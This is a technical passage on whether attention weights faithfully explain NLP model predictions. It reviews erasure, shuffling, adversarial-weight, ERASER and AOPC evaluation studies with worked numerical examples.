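They also note that they tested only the final attention layer and only one way of computing the weights, additive attention. Chrysostomou and Aletras extended the comparison to scaled dot-product attention, the kind used in transformers, although they too placed a single attention layer on top of each encoder. With additive attention, flipping the decision required deleting an average of 44 percent of the words in attention order and 32 percent in product order. With scaled dot-product attention, the gap was wider, at 60 and 41 percent.

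## Why a weight on a position is not a weight on a word

A heatmap shows each attention weight over a word, but the attention layer applies that weight to the vector the encoder produced at the word's position. The encoder mixes information between positions, so zeroing the weight at "waste" removes one vector but can leave the influence of "waste" in neighboring vectors. This may be one reason removing heavily weighted items leaves so many decisions unchanged.

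### One word through three encoders

When a bidirectional recurrent encoder processes the sentence "The ending was a waste of time", the left-to-right pass carries information about "waste" to "of" and "time", and the right-to-left pass carries it to "a", "was", "ending" and "The". The vectors at all seven positions can therefore hold information about "waste".

Serrano and Smith's convolutional encoder computes each vector from two windows, one covering the word and two neighbors on either side, and the other covering the word and one neighbor on either side. Information about "waste" can therefore reach only the five positions from "was" to "time", however long the review is. In a flat model without an encoder, each attended item is a word's own embedding, so only the vector at "waste" depends on "waste".

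The review "Lovely cast, wasted" shows the effect on an erasure test, using invented numbers. Its words carry evidence of +1, 0 and −4 for the positive class, and their attention weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The encoder mixes information between words, so each vector contains half of its own word's evidence and a quarter of the evidence from each of the other two words.

| Probability of "positive" | No mixing | Mixing |
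|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Item at "wasted" erased | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Word "wasted" deleted from the text | 0.66 | 0.60 |

With mixing, erasing the item at "wasted" doesn't flip the decision, because the other two vectors each hold a quarter of that word's evidence. Deleting the word does flip it. (The last row assumes that the remaining words keep the same shares and the same relative weights.)

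If $m_{t,j}$ is the share of word $j$'s evidence that the vector at position $t$ receives, the word's effective weight is

$$w_j = \sum_t \alpha_t \, m_{t,j}$$

The word "wasted" has a share of 0.425, compared with 0.7 in the heatmap, and "Lovely" has a share of 0.30, compared with 0.2. The share equals the heatmap weight for every word only if the encoder doesn't mix information between positions. Real encoders are nonlinear, so the shares change from text to text, and readers can't calculate them from the heatmap.

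### Less mixing, earlier flips

Serrano and Smith suspected that their recurrent encoders were spreading the evidence from a few informative words across many vectors. They cite a similar problem in machine translation, where recurrent encoders can shift a word's information so that the attention weights are off by one word.

The results from their flat models support this suspicion. When they zeroed weights in order until the decision flipped, the convolutional models flipped much sooner than the recurrent ones, and the models without an encoder flipped sooner still. In the Amazon model without an encoder, only 0.5 to 12.4 percent of reviews needed more than half of their items erased, depending on the ranking. The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was smaller in the hierarchical models. These models attend to only a handful of sentences, so a sentence and its near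 neighbors already make up much of the text.

Early flips have other possible causes. Random erasure orders also mostly flipped the decision sooner in the models without an encoder, which suggests that those decisions were fragile. These models were also 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the flat recurrent models. Serrano and Smith add that without an encoder the embeddings must encode the decision, which is especially hard on Amazon, where the number of reviews is very large relative to the vocabulary.

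Comparing rankings within the same classifier avoids most of these problems. Attention did better with less mixing in these comparisons too, because ranking tokens by attention worked as well as ranking them by gradient only in the models without an encoder. Even in those models, ranking by the product of weight and gradient often required fewer erasures than ranking by attention alone.

Jain and Wallace found a similar contrast without erasing attended items. They replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that transforms each word's embedding separately, and the attention layer then averages the results. On IMDB, the average Kendall's tau between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. On 20 Newsgroups, it rose from 0.08 to 0.65 for one class and from 0.13 to 0.66 for the other. Attention's agreement with leave-one-out also rose, by about 0.375 on average across the tasks. They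 suggest that the problem with the LSTM is that attention is computed over vectors that all the words may influence, but the weights are presented as if they belonged to single words.

Part of this rise follows from algebra. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute gradients. Without mixing, and ignoring constants in the encoder, a word's gradient score is then proportional to

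$$\alpha_t \, |s_t|$$

where $s_t$ is the evidence in the word's vector. The attention weight is a factor in the score that it is supposed to predict, so a high correlation is unsurprising. With an LSTM, the score instead sums the word's effects through every position, each multiplied by a different weight. The high tau therefore doesn't show that the attention layer has become better at finding important words. It shows that a weight now multiplies the evidence of the word printed beneath it, which is what readers of a heatmap assume.

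Removing the encoder doesn't work for every task, because some tasks need it to mix information across words. In experiments by Mohankumar and colleagues, a model that processed each word separately before the attention layer reached 88.3 percent accuracy on IMDB, close to the LSTM's 89.5. On a simple question-answering task it reached only 42 percent, while the LSTM reached 99.1.

### The vector and the word at the same position

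Meister and colleagues compared attention weights with the importance of the input words and, separately, of the attended vectors. For a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB, the tau between attention and gradients was 0.36 for words and 0.77 for vectors. With leave-one-out, it was 0.31 for words and 0.79 for vectors. Attention weights thus matched the importance ranking of the vectors far more closely than that of the words.

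The gradient figure for items is weaker evidence than the leave-one-out figure. Meister and colleagues measure an item's importance by the length of its gradient vector. When the attention weights are held fixed, this length is proportional to the item's attention weight, whatever evidence the item contains. The leave-one-out figure also depends on what the item's vector contains, but it doesn't show the same pattern in their small transformer, where the tau on IMDB was 0.20 for words and 0.10 for items.

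They also measured how evenly the words of a text influence a single vector, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The LSTM averaged 0.71 on IMDB. A 179-word review would get this score if about 40 of its words had equal influence and the rest had none.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried to make the vectors less similar while keeping a recurrent encoder. Their diversity-trained LSTM adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the average cosine between the vectors and their mean. Their orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new vector the part that lies along the sum of the earlier ones. On IMDB, the average cosine fell from 0.69 to 0.08 with the penalty and to 0.18 with the subtraction, and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. On several datasets, when they erased items in order of attention weight, decisions flipped much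 sooner than with the ordinary LSTM.

They conclude that the new attention weights are faithful, but the flips support this only for the vectors. Vectors can differ greatly without each representing the word at its position. If an encoder moved every word's information one position to the right, the vectors would be just as diverse and the output would flip just as quickly, but every highlight in the heatmap would be on the wrong word.

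In a separate experiment more relevant to words, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second model to pick out a short set of words from which the classifier could still predict almost as accurately. On IMDB, the share of attention on these words rose from 47 percent in the ordinary LSTM to 76 percent in the diversity-trained one, even though the sets shrank from 22 to 17 percent of the review. On Amazon, the share rose only from 35 to 40 percent, while the sets grew from 16 to 24 percent of the text.

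### Erasing an item or deleting a word

Erasing at the attention layer tests whether the decision depends on the vector at a position, given everything else the encoder has computed, while deleting a word from the input tests whether the decision would change without that word. Erasure can have a smaller or larger effect than deletion. In "not good", the vector at "good" may already reflect the negation, so erasing the vector at "not" could change nothing while deleting "not" reverses the decision. Conversely, erasing the vector at "good" could remove information about both words.

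Chrysostomou and Aletras delete words because they treat an importance score as a score for the input word at that position. Most readers of heatmaps make the same assumption, so deletion is the more direct test of what they believe, though it doesn't isolate the attention layer.

The table gives the average percentage of words that had to go before the decision flipped, for each encoder. BERT is a transformer, the GRU is a recurrent encoder like the LSTM, the CNN is convolutional, and the MLP processes each word separately. Integrated gradients rank the words themselves, while the other three rankings start from the attention layer. (The last column averages the published results for the five datasets and two kinds of attention.)

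| Encoder | Attention | Gradient | Weight times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59 | 52 | 52 | 55 |
| LSTM | 56 | 44 | 44 | 33 |
| GRU | 57 | 46 | 43 | 31 |
| CNN | 45 | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| MLP | 41 | 21 | 17 | 22 |

Leftover information in neighboring vectors can't explain the late flips here, because the encoder never processes the deleted words. But when an encoder mixes information across positions, a ranking of positions can still be a poor ranking of words. The table fits this explanation for four of the five encoders. With the recurrent encoders, ranking by integrated gradients takes far fewer deletions to flip the output than ranking by the product of weight and gradient. With the CNN the two are nearly equal, and with the MLP the product does better. BERT is the exception, because it mixes information across positions and yet integrated gradients do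 slightly worse than the product.

The MLP also shows that mixing can't be the whole problem with attention. Without mixing, deleting a word is equivalent to erasing its item, because the softmax rescales the remaining weights in the same way. The attention order still requires 41 percent of the words, compared with 17 percent for the product order. Even without mixing, attention weights leave out signed evidence.

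Chrysostomou and Aletras propose multiplying each weighted vector by a learned score that depends on the word but not its context. The simplest version cut the share of words the product order needed from 44 to 20 percent for the LSTM and from 43 to 16 percent for the GRU. For the MLP, which had no mixing to counteract, the share fell only from 17 to 15 percent. Ranking by attention weight alone improved much less for the LSTM, from 56 to 48 percent.

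### Mixing at every layer

A transformer mixes information between positions in every layer, so a weight in a late layer applies to a vector that has already been mixed many times. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in the 12-layer version of BERT. They used gradients to estimate each input token's share of the total contribution to the vector at each position.

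A position's own token contributed a median share of 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would be about 1.7 percent. The position's own token was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30 percent of positions.

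Brunner and colleagues could usually identify the token a vector started from. They trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, looked for the nearest embedding in the same text, and found the right token 93 percent of the time. A token can therefore be recovered from its vector even when most of the vector's content comes from elsewhere. For this reason, knowing which word a vector started from doesn't justify treating the attention weight on the vector as a weight on that word.

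Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested attention rankings by removing tokens inside four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. In these models, the attention layer averages value vectors, which it computes from the vectors at each position. The contribution weight of token $j$ to the output $o_i$ at position $i$ is

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

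where $v_j$ is the value vector after the layer's output projection. For example, suppose one token has a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.2, while another has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2 pointing the same way. Their contributions are 0.19 and 0.81.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in four ways: by raw attention, by attention times the length of the value vector, by that product divided by the length of the output, and by the absolute contribution weight. For each ranking, they set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, letting each change affect later layers. They then measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the actual text a lower probability. A good ranking should produce a large rise. They also removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should raise perplexity only slightly.

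Raw attention performed worst on math problems and educational web pages. Including the length of the value vector helped, dividing by the length of the output added little, and including direction helped most. Removing the tokens with the lowest contribution weights also preserved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice and reading tests at higher removal rates than removing tokens by the other rankings did.

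Attention weights alone explain 5.5 percent of the variance in Llama's contribution weights. Excluding the first token raises this to 44.9 percent, and adding direction raises it further to 83.4 percent. These figures measure how much attention weights and contribution weights differ. Only the removal experiment tests which better indicates importance.

The experiment still tests positions more than words. In a late layer, the value vector at "waste" contains information from other tokens, just as an attended item does in a recurrent classifier. Removing a token's value vectors from every head and layer would stop its information from reaching any other position, since attention is the only route between positions. But each head ranks tokens separately, so a token removed from one head may remain in another.

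The main comparison protects "sinks" from removal. These are the first token and others whose vectors closely resemble it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token receives an average of 71 percent of the attention and makes 14 percent of the contribution. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens that attention ranked highest made the models collapse immediately. They take this as a sign that attention wrongly ranks sinks as the most critical tokens.

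In the removal test, however, a larger rise in perplexity is supposed to indicate a better ranking, and by that standard the sinks *were* critical. In another experiment that supports this view, perplexity rose steadily as they shrank the first token's value vector to zero. They conclude that the token counteracts the combined effect of many small weights elsewhere. Leaving sinks out makes sense for finding out which meaningful words matter, but the poor result for raw attention applies only to that narrower question.

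## Reassigning attention weights instead of removing them

Erasing an item removes its vector from the classifier. Jain and Wallace ran two further tests that keep every vector and only redistribute the attention weights among them. They reasoned that if a heatmap explains a prediction, a very different heatmap should go with a different prediction. If the prediction stays the same, a reader has little reason to believe one heatmap over the other.

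### Shuffling the weights

For each text, Jain and Wallace ran the classifier once and kept the encoder's vectors fixed. They then randomly shuffled the attention weights among the positions, recomputed the output and measured its total variation distance from the original. In a two-class model, this distance is the change in either class's probability. They repeated the shuffle 100 times and recorded the median distance.

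In the earlier example, three items have evidence −2, −2 and +1 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give an output of 0.15. After a shuffle, the output depends only on the third item's weight. It is 0.15, 0.25 or 0.45 when that weight is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6, so the median change is about 0.10. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the sigmoid's input equals the plain mean of the evidence, here −1. The test therefore compares the learned weights with close to equal weights plus random variation.

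The median change was 0.006 for the review that calls the film a waste of time. Many other texts also had small median changes, even when one word held a large share of the attention. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) note that Mohankumar and colleagues found the same when they shuffled the weights of ordinary LSTM classifiers.

The main exception was the diabetes task, where shuffling the weights changed the output a lot when the classifier predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in a hospital summary indicate diabetes almost with certainty, so the predicted probability drops sharply when those words lose their weight.

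Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why most other outputs barely change. They computed the probability that a classifier would give its predicted class if a single item received all the attention. With additive attention, this probability averaged 0.89 on AG News, 0.71 on SST and 0.63 on IMDB. On AG News, most items would lead to the same decision by themselves, so it hardly matters which of them has the largest weight.

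Because the sigmoid saturates, a large change in evidence can also produce only a small change in probability. Raising its input from −8 to −5 increases the probability by only 0.006. Counting wrong decisions avoids this problem. When Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the weights of trained classifiers, the F1 score fell by 3.9 points on AG News, 13.4 on IMDB and 22.4 on the anemia task. This shows that the weights matter to many decisions, especially in long texts.

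### Searching for the most different weights

In their other test, Jain and Wallace searched for weights as different as possible from the learned ones that leave the output almost unchanged. They call these weights adversarial. If $\alpha$ is the original set of weights and $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ are the alternatives, the search maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JS}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JS}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)})$$

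subject to

$$\mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha^{(i)}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The first sum grows as the alternatives differ more from the original weights, and the second grows as the alternatives differ more from one another. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice, they replaced the strict limit with a penalty of 500 times the average amount by which the alternatives exceeded it. The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, but a maximization has to subtract it. They then recorded the largest divergence among the alternatives that stayed within the limit.

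The Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum of about 0.69 only when no word receives weight in both sets of weights. Jain and Wallace often found alternatives close to this maximum. In the film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction. Very different weights were only slightly harder to find when the original attention was concentrated on one word. The diabetes-positive cases were again the exception, with low divergences.

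The three-item example shows how easily such alternatives arise. Moving all of the first item's weight to the second changes the weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0, 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.29, but the output is exactly the same because the two items carry the same evidence. Both heatmaps highlight good evidence for the negative class, so neither makes the other misleading. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility, though they would prefer a model to highlight all plausible explanations.

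By contrast, the word "was" is not in itself a reason to dislike a film. But the search keeps the vector at "was" fixed, and that vector may contain information about "waste", so the result is weak evidence that the classifier could ignore "waste".

### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention weights cannot be chosen independently of the rest of the model. The attention layer computes them from the encoder's vectors, using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. The adversarial search picks new weights separately for each text, and there may be no single set of parameters that would produce them all. Jain and Wallace concede that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under the trained attention layer.

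This objection is good against the claim that the classifier could just as well have attended to "was", but less convincing against the claim that the output barely depends on the weights. Testing whether one part of a system affects the result often requires setting that part to a value it would not take on its own, as Serrano and Smith did when they set attention weights to zero.

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, support the objection with a theory of causal explanation from the philosophy of science that requires "surgical" interventions, which change one variable while holding the other relevant variables constant. They argue that changing attention weights can't meet this standard because the earlier layers belong to the same system, and conclude that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation. This conclusion is too strong for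 a model with one attention layer, where an experimenter can keep the encoder's vectors fixed and change only the weights. The difficulty arises when someone uses the result to draw conclusions about words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also deny that an explanation has to be the only one. A two-class classifier reduces an average IMDB review of 179 words to a single number, and many combinations of 179 weights will give the same number, so finding another combination is unsurprising. However, they accept that uniqueness matters if attention is supposed to show which words are responsible for the output. If a model can produce the same prediction with very different weights, its weights don't show which words are responsible.

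Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace had no baseline for normal variation. Training runs on the same data can end with different attention weights because they start from different random numbers, so a divergence of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how much ordinary runs differ. To measure this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random seeds. On SST, the weights were surprisingly similar across seeds, which makes large adversarial differences there more remarkable. The weights for diabetes-negative summaries already varied widely between seeds, so the adversarial differences are less impressive.

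### Equal weights for every word

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models with equal attention weights to test whether a task needs attention. On 20 Newsgroups, these models did almost as well as the ordinary ones. The table compares the F1 scores of the two kinds of model on the other tasks. The last column comes from a different experiment, in which Tutek and Šnajder trained a model with ordinary attention and made the weights equal only after training.

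| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights during training | Fall in F1 when weights become equal after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.028 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.100 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.216 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | to zero |

Training with equal weights barely lowers performance on AG News but lowers it by seven points on the diabetes task. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can't be an explanation where the model doesn't need it, and they drop AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their later experiments. This test measures how well a model can learn the task without favoring some words over others at the attention layer. It doesn't show which word mattered in any text, because every word has the same weight.

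A classifier may rely on something that another classifier can do without. On the diabetes task, a model that never had learned attention weights reaches an F1 score of 0.706, but a model trained with them scores zero when it loses them, meaning it no longer identifies any diabetes cases correctly. The two groups trained their own models, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

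How much a trained model relies on its attention weights also depends on the encoder. In a preliminary experiment on IMDB, Tutek and Šnajder found that making the weights equal after training lowered F1 by 10.0 points with one LSTM layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. More layers can mix more information between positions, which would make the vectors more interchangeable.

They then tried to make the weights matter more by penalizing the distance between each word's embedding and the encoder's vector at the same position. On SST, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 18.0 points with the penalty, compared with 5.0 without it, while accuracy with the learned weights hardly changed. They count this greater sensitivity in favor of attention, because fewer alternative heatmaps give the same output. But they say it doesn't yet show that a high weight marks an important word.

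Some of the largest falls need careful interpretation. With the same penalty on IMDB, equal weights reduced F1 from 87 to about 31, below the score of about 50 expected from random guessing on two classes of equal size. This is probably because averaging over many neutral words shifts most reviews to the negative side of the threshold. The model may still separate good reviews from bad ones fairly well, but with the threshold in the wrong place.

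Findings from classification may not carry over to other tasks. Bastings and Filippova point out that random attention weights have little effect on text classification, whereas equal weights substantially degrade machine translation.

### Learned weights as a guide for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested whether learned attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They built a classifier that processes each word separately, without an LSTM, and forced it to use a fixed set of weights for each text in both training and testing. The table gives the F1 scores for weights from four sources.

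| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-level model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse on three of the four tasks with the adversarial weights, which came from a jointly trained model described below. On IMDB it scored 0.700 with the adversarial weights, compared with 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and 0.863 with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception, the anemia task, to its large share of positive examples and to adversarial weights that differed less from the originals.

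These results are good evidence that attention weights aren't arbitrary. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because weights can help a second model without showing why the first one produced its output. The LSTM computes its weights after processing the whole text, so the weights may also carry some information about its prediction. If the LSTM tends to give more weight to praise in reviews it classifies as positive and to complaints in the others, the word-level model can partly copy the LSTM's predictions from the weights.

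The poor results for adversarial weights are similarly ambiguous. If the adversarial LSTM relies on an informative vector at an uninformative word, the word-level model does badly because it receives only the word. A low score therefore shows that the weights are a poor guide to useful words, but not that they misrepresent the adversarial model.

### An adversary trained on all the texts together

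To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model to imitate the outputs of an ordinary one while using different attention weights. A single set of parameters had to work for all the texts. For each text, the adversary $a$ and the base model $b$ give the loss

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \log \frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}}$$

Training lowers this loss by making the outputs more similar and the weights more different. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the weights different. The table shows selected results for two tasks, with distances averaged over the test texts.

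| Task | $\lambda$ | Divergence between weights | Distance between outputs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| IMDB | 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| IMDB | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
| Diabetes | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.643 |

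On IMDB, one consistent model can use attention weights very different from the base model's and classify reviews equally well. At a divergence of 0.615, its outputs differ from the base model's by 0.022 on average, more than double the limit of 0.01 in the original search. But even a model trained only to imitate the base model's outputs differs by 0.011, so that limit is too strict for a retrained model. On the diabetes task, F1 falls by about nine points at a similar divergence. Attention is easiest to manipulate on SST, where F1 is 0.823 at a divergence of 0.514.

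Wiegreffe and Pinter read most of these results as support for the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but they call the extent of the effect in the original search "a considerable exaggeration". In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", for example, the original search puts all the attention on a single word, while their adversary leaves several words with weights above 0.1. They also accept that their results should worry anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation in attention weights. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they later told general readers that such alternative weights exist but are less common than others had claimed, and that the answer depends on the task and dataset.

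Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment but were reluctant to draw conclusions from it. Because the adversary has to copy the base model's outputs, including its mistakes, it may have to rely on similar patterns in the text and so end up with similar weights. The test could then underestimate how different the weights of an equally accurate model can be. It is also unclear from a high divergence whether the new weights highlight irrelevant words or another good reason for the same decision.

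A retrained adversary is a different model from the original, so their heatmaps may differ even if each is faithful to its own model's computation. The experiment shows that accuracy on a task doesn't determine where a model attends, but it doesn't show whether the highlighted words caused the original classifier's output.

### Shifting attention in language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, applied a related test to models that predict the next token. They had evidence that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) help some models use earlier context. To test whether more attention to these tokens would help further, they added a constant to the tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every layer and head. The largest constant was 2, which multiplies a function token's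 weight relative to other tokens by about 7.4.

They first checked that the attention had moved. At a distance of five tokens, the average weight on function tokens rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in Llama 3.2 1B. But they found no significant benefit in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. In OPT-1.3B, gains of up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances came with losses of up to 1.5 points at longer ones, and the overall effect was about zero. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model did worse, though this result comes from only two runs.

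Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. A vector can influence other positions only through attention, so if these tokens' vectors matter, some attention to them must matter too. The experiment shows that a uniform increase in attention to them doesn't help on average, but many individual predictions could still have changed.

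They also confirmed the shift only at five tokens, although the missing benefits at 40 to 90 tokens are central to their argument. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", which they define as the decline of attention with distance, but they don't explain how they scored the models' predictions in this experiment.

Reassigning attention can change answers in other settings. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, sometimes after extra reasoning steps in their internal vectors. The experiment removed those steps and changed only how the model distributed its attention over the image while answering, keeping the total attention on the image fixed. This recovered some of the correct answers that the extra steps had made possible, but only 49 to 60 percent of them even with what the paper calls oracle attention. The experiment used only settings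 where attention had already shown a clear difference.

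## Scores that average over many removals

Counting erasures until the decision flips gives no number for a text whose decision never flips. A common alternative is to remove a fixed share of the top-ranked tokens and record how far the predicted class's probability falls. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built two widely used scores on this idea in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label.

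### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $r$ be the top-ranked tokens of a text $x$, let $x \setminus r$ be the text without them, and let $P_c$ be the probability of the class $c$ that the model predicts for the full text. The two scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P_c(x) - P_c(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P_c(x) - P_c(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top-ranked tokens are removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens are kept, so a low score is good, although the name suggests the opposite. Either score is negative if the probability rises on the altered text.

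Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "lifeless", the model gives it a 0.96 probability of being negative, and the ranking puts "dull" first. The probability might be 0.93 without that word and 0.90 with only that word, so comprehensiveness is 0.03 and sufficiency is 0.06. "Dull" is enough for the model to classify the review as negative, but removing it changes little because "lifeless" supports the same classification, so comprehensiveness alone would make "dull" look irrelevant.

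Someone still has to choose how many tokens to remove. DeYoung and colleagues offer two answers. One is to take as many tokens as the human annotators marked on average in that dataset. The other is to remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent in turn and average the results:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big[P_c(x) - P_c(x \setminus r_k)\big]$$

Here $r_k$ contains the tokens up to cut-off $k$, and $|B|$ is 5. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", a measure from work on images. On a plot of the probability against the share of tokens removed, a good ranking makes the curve drop early and leaves a large area above it. Sufficiency has an analogous average. If $k=0$ stands for the untouched text, its term is zero, so comprehensiveness can't exceed five sixths of the original probability.

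The table gives the averaged scores for five of the datasets, with comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second. The classifier is BERT followed by an LSTM and a layer of additive attention.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129, 0.097 | 0.142, 0.112 | 0.187, 0.093 | 0.058, 0.330 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 0.037, 0.122 | 0.059, 0.136 | 0.212, 0.014 | 0.034, 0.122 |
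| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.036, 0.052 | 0.077, 0.064 | 0.213, −0.079 | 0.029, 0.081 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.080, 0.217 | 0.124, 0.226 | 0.223, 0.143 | 0.072, 0.224 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.105, 0.583 | 0.180, 0.472 | 0.437, 0.389 | 0.081, 0.487 |

Attention has lower comprehensiveness than gradients and LIME on all seven datasets, and on FEVER it barely beats a random order. Attention does better on sufficiency, where it beats gradients on five of the seven. The comparison favors LIME because LIME fits its scores to the model's outputs on copies of the text with words missing, which is close to what the test measures.

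DeYoung and colleagues also compared the rankings with the passages that people marked. Attention agreed with the annotators better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, including film reviews. By these measures, attention was often more plausible than LIME but less faithful.

### What an average records and what a flip records

A graded score reflects a large loss of confidence even when it falls just short of changing the predicted class, but the score may not show whether the class ever changed.

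Suppose a two-class model makes a prediction with a probability of 0.97. Removing words according to one ranking lowers the probability by 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.90 at the five cut-offs. Another ranking lowers it by 0.24 at every cut-off. Both have an AOPC of 0.20. The decision flips under the first ranking once half the text is gone, but under the second the probability stays at 0.73 and the decision never flips. This difference matters to a reader who wants to know which words the decision depended on.

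The size of the fall also depends on the starting probability. A probability of 0.55 can't fall by more than 0.55, so confident predictions can contribute more to an average over many texts.

AOPC also depends on the choice of cut-offs. Suppose a single word decides the output of a 132-word review, and removing it lowers the probability from 1 to 0. If AOPC averages over all 132 removals, a ranking that puts this word first scores 1.00 and one that puts it tenth scores 0.93. With the five ERASER cut-offs, the same two rankings score 0.83 and 0.50. Averaging over every removal therefore gives only a small penalty for mistakes near the top of the ranking when the text is long, and AOPC scores from two papers may not be comparable.

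### Perfect explanations with different scores

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found a more basic problem, which appears when people compare scores across models. They average over every removal. For a model $f$, a text of $N$ tokens and an order of removal $r$,

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(f,x,r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{1:i})\big]$$

where $r_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens in the order. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when tokens go from the highest-ranked to the lowest. Sufficiency is the AOPC in the opposite order, since removing tokens from the bottom leaves the top-ranked ones in place. The best possible comprehensiveness is thus the highest AOPC of any order, and the best possible sufficiency is the lowest.

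Four toy models illustrate the problem. Each has four inputs that are 1 when present and 0 when removed, and outputs 1.0 when all four are present.

| Model | Output | Falls in the best order for comprehensiveness | Highest AOPC | Lowest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, spread out | $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Linear, concentrated | $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
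| OR | $0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$ | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| AND | $0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$ | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.65 |

In a linear model, the correct importance of an input is its coefficient, so the correct ranking is known. For the spread-out model, this ranking removes $x_4$, $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_3$ in turn, and the average fall is 0.75. For the concentrated model, the correct ranking scores 0.90. Both rankings are correct, and the second scores higher only because that model relies mostly on one input, so most of the output disappears at the first removal.

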